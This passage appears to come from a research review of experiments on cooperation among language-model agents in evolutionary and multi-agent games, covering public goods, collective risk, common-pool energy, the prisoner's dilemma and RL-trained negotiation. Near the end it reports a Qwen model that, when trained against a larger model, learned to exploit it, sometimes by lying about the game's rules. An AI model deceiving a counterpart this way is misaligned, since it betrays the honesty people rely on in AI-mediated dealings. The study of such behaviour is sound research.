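The probability that user i copies user j is

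1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))),

where πᵢ and πⱼ are their scores and β sets how strongly scores matter. At the researchers' setting of β = 1, a user copies an equally successful one half the time. Even the largest possible difference in scores raises this only to 73 percent, so success has a mild influence in any one generation. Each simulation ran for 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations.

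| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective attitude | Welfare | Most common combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish |

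In the public goods game, a score of 4 percent means that players receive about 1.04 points per round, compared with 1 if nobody contributed. The 23 percent in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24 percent that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. In the common pool game, the average player's total over 20 rounds falls from about 39 points to 10.

The agents don't learn new strategies, so the population changes only when users switch to another model or instruction. Unlike reinforcement learners, these users copy a model and instruction that worked for someone else, which may have worked because that person's agent had unusually cooperative partners. They don't copy the strategy itself, because users of real assistants rarely know it.

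The simulated users care only about payoffs. Real users might keep an altruistic assistant on principle, stay loyal to a brand, or find switching too much trouble, so Willis and colleagues present the results as showing the direction of pressure, not as a forecast. The researchers also used small models at low reasoning effort to save money, and allowed the agents only two actions and no communication. Agents that could talk might agree on who should contribute, especially in the collective risk game.

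### Why small groups protect cooperators

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four to group selection, in which successful groups spread their members' behaviour. A selfish player earns more than the cooperators in its own group, but a cooperative group can earn more than a selfish one. In the public goods game, each player gets 2 points in a group of four contributors and 1 point in a group of four defectors. If half of all users have a Collective attitude, a Collective user has a one in eight chance of being grouped with three others. In a group of 64, it would almost never have only Collective partners.

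This can't be the whole explanation, because the groups are random and a Selfish user is as likely as a Collective user to have three Collective partners. If every player had a fixed action, contributing would lower a player's average payoff by half a point in groups of four, regardless of how many groups were fully cooperative. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 16 games per generation instead of 4, which reduces the effect of luck with partners. Welfare in groups of four barely changed, at 63 percent in the public goods game and 90 percent in the common pool game.

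A likelier reason is that the strategies respond to each other, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game with n players and contributions doubled, contributing costs a player 1 − 2/n, and each contribution from somebody else brings it 2/n. A contribution therefore pays for itself if it leads to more than

(1 − 2/n) / (2/n) = (n − 2)/2

further contributions by others. That is one in a group of four and 31 in a group of 64. A single cooperator is also a third of what each partner sees in a group of four, but only one of 63 in the larger group, where few strategies will react to it.

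Group size therefore changes the incentives as well as the mix of partners. Increasing the multiplier with group size could separate the two effects, but Willis and colleagues kept it at 2. They did vary the strength of imitation, and the risk was still greater in larger groups.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which the agents' prompts evolved. The prompts collapsed into defection under selection between individuals, but stayed prosocial when selection was between groups.

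Willis and colleagues suggest supporting cooperation with reputations, communication or restrictions on what agents may do. But *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that some welfare is lost under any common set of rules if contracts can't distinguish all the circumstances that matter, and argues for agents that give weight to others' welfare.

### Cooperation in pairs

Selection often favours cooperation when strategies from language models play in pairs. In *Not a Monolith* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar asked each of four Chinese models at or near the frontier for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A fifth model translated all the strategies into code so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

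Each population had 12 agents and evolved by a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another agent. The process ends when all 12 have the same attitude. The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive in 500 simulations per setting. In the versions with errors, 10 percent of moves were reversed.

| Model | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, with errors |
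|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Expected if payoffs had no effect | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, aggressive strategies did much worse than chance. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated, and its cooperative ones retaliated almost at once, so the aggressors earned about 1 point per round while cooperators earned 3 with each other. Errors removed most of the cooperators' advantage, probably by setting off retaliation, as happens between tit-for-tat players.

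*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar bias towards cooperation in Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller models. It does not determine whether population size or selection method explains why its results differ from those with hundreds of agents. The number of players in each game seems at least as important, because an agent in an anonymous group can't single out a defector.

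The results also depend on the underlying model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a game of giving, and the better-performing half of each generation survived and passed on advice about it. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5. The design couldn't rule out that the new agents' strategies drifted in one direction regardless of which agents survived.

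### Contributions that ignore the risk

An agent may contribute to its group out of habit rather than benevolence. In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues tested this with five models in 3,950 games. Six players started with 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, the players lost all their remaining units with probability p.

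If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, everyone keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group only if p is above 1/2. At p = 0, contributing helps nobody, so neither caution nor concern for others can explain it.

The table shows results for groups of six identical models. The last two columns cover all 11 risk levels from 0 to 1, over which the best possible average payoff is 25.5.

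| Model | Units given at zero risk | At zero risk, told that only own payoff matters | Games reaching the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok gave about a fair share at every positive level of risk. In the original version of the game, half of the human groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1. Four models also contributed at zero risk. The original prompt stated that the group "must" reach the target, but removing this and similar wording made little difference.

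Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered stopped most contributions at zero risk. Under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave less at low risk than at high risk, with 7.7 units at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.9. Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 at both. When asked separately which plan had the higher payoff at a given risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, but their contributions did not change. Extreme caution could explain some of these contributions, but not those made at zero risk.

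The researchers also placed each model with five scripted partners. If the partners always gave 0, the target was out of reach, and if they always gave 4, they reached it without help, so the best response to both was to give nothing. No model consistently did this. Claude, Gemini and GPT almost stopped giving once the outcome was certain, but Qwen and Grok kept giving and wasted between 8 and 16 units per game. The models played optimally in 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best response was to give the fair share.

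Such habits can fail when different models play together. Six Gemini agents always reached the target by giving exactly 2 units per round. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gives nothing in the last round. Claude's groups gave slightly more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target without Qwen's last contribution.

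Finally, Huynh and colleagues calculated which models would spread by imitation in populations of different sizes, keeping groups at six players. In a population of six, everyone is in the same group, so whoever contributes least always earns the most. Selection favoured Qwen, and at p = 0.9 selection reduced the success rate to 47 percent, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random. In a population of 30, Gemini's successful groups could outperform other groups, and selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A larger population can therefore help cooperators, even though larger groups hurt them in the experiments by Willis and colleagues.

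These results come from one game, played in English, with ten games per condition.

### Draining a shared energy reserve

Agents that care only about themselves can still have good reason to preserve a resource they will need later. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether language models would do so. Each of four copies of a model managed a household's electricity for 24 rounds, with instructions to keep its own supply running. The prompt included a warning that heavy use of a shared reserve could reduce later capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

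Each household needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round beyond what it produced, or 11 kWh for all four. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and regrew fastest when half full. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve regrew and measured the "reserve gap", the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of its half-full level.

| Fastest possible regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
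|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The agents kept the reserve healthy when it could regrow as fast as they needed. At the slowest regrowth rate, they could still have done so by saving about 0.46 kWh per household each night, less than 5 percent of the household's demand, but 29 of 30 groups drained the reserve almost completely. They then had to buy power from the grid, and more than 93 percent of these purchases came in the second half of the run.

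To see whether selfishness explained this, the researchers calculated what purely self-interested players would do. These players preserved the reserve with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 but drained it at γ = 0.90, which gives later rounds less weight, with gaps of 0.36 and 0.58 at the two slowest rates. The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, although poor planning or a failure to understand regrowth could have the same effect. The comparison is approximate because the calculated players used the same fractions of their available options whatever the state of the reserve.

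At the slowest rate, high reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no significant difference to GPT's or Grok's. Willis and colleagues used low effort in their experiments, which may have made some models look worse, but higher effort would not necessarily solve the problem. None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

### Training language models against each other

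Language models can also learn from a reward formula, as the agents in earlier sections did. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three two-player games. When each agent learned from its own reward, they all ended up playing greedily, including those that had started out fairly cooperative.

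In one game, Trust-and-Split, two agents exchange messages and then divide ten coins. In each round the coins are worth 10 points each to one agent and 1 point each to the other, and neither knows at first which value it has. If both demand all the coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points. If they always give all the coins to the agent that values them more, they average 50.

The table shows rewards per round for three kinds of trained agent. The third used a method called Advantage Alignment.

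| First agent / second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward / own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards / summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards / own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment / Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment / own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment / summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum of both rewards (w = 1) did almost as well as possible with each other, but a greedy partner exploited them. Advantage Alignment avoids most of this by making the agent's benevolence conditional. At step t, agent 1 learns from

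A₁(t) + w(t)·A₂(t), where w(t) = βγ·Σ γ^(t−k)·A₁(k).

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, meaning how much better an action turned out for each agent than expected. The sum runs over earlier steps k, and β sets the strength of the effect. When the game has recently gone well for agent 1, w(t) is positive and training favours actions that help its partner, but when it has gone badly, w(t) is negative and training favours actions that hurt the partner. The result resembles tit-for-tat. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where joint cooperation earns each agent 3 points per round, pairs trained this way earned 2.96 and pairs trained without the added term earned 1.

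Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. The smaller model learned to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by lying about the rules that determine who values the coins more. When they instead trained a new learner against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner learned to cooperate because greedy play did not increase its reward.

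The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and training broke down in all three runs with another model, Olmo 3. The method also needs information about the partner's rewards during training, and competing companies might not share this information. Piche and colleagues tested it only with pairs of agents.
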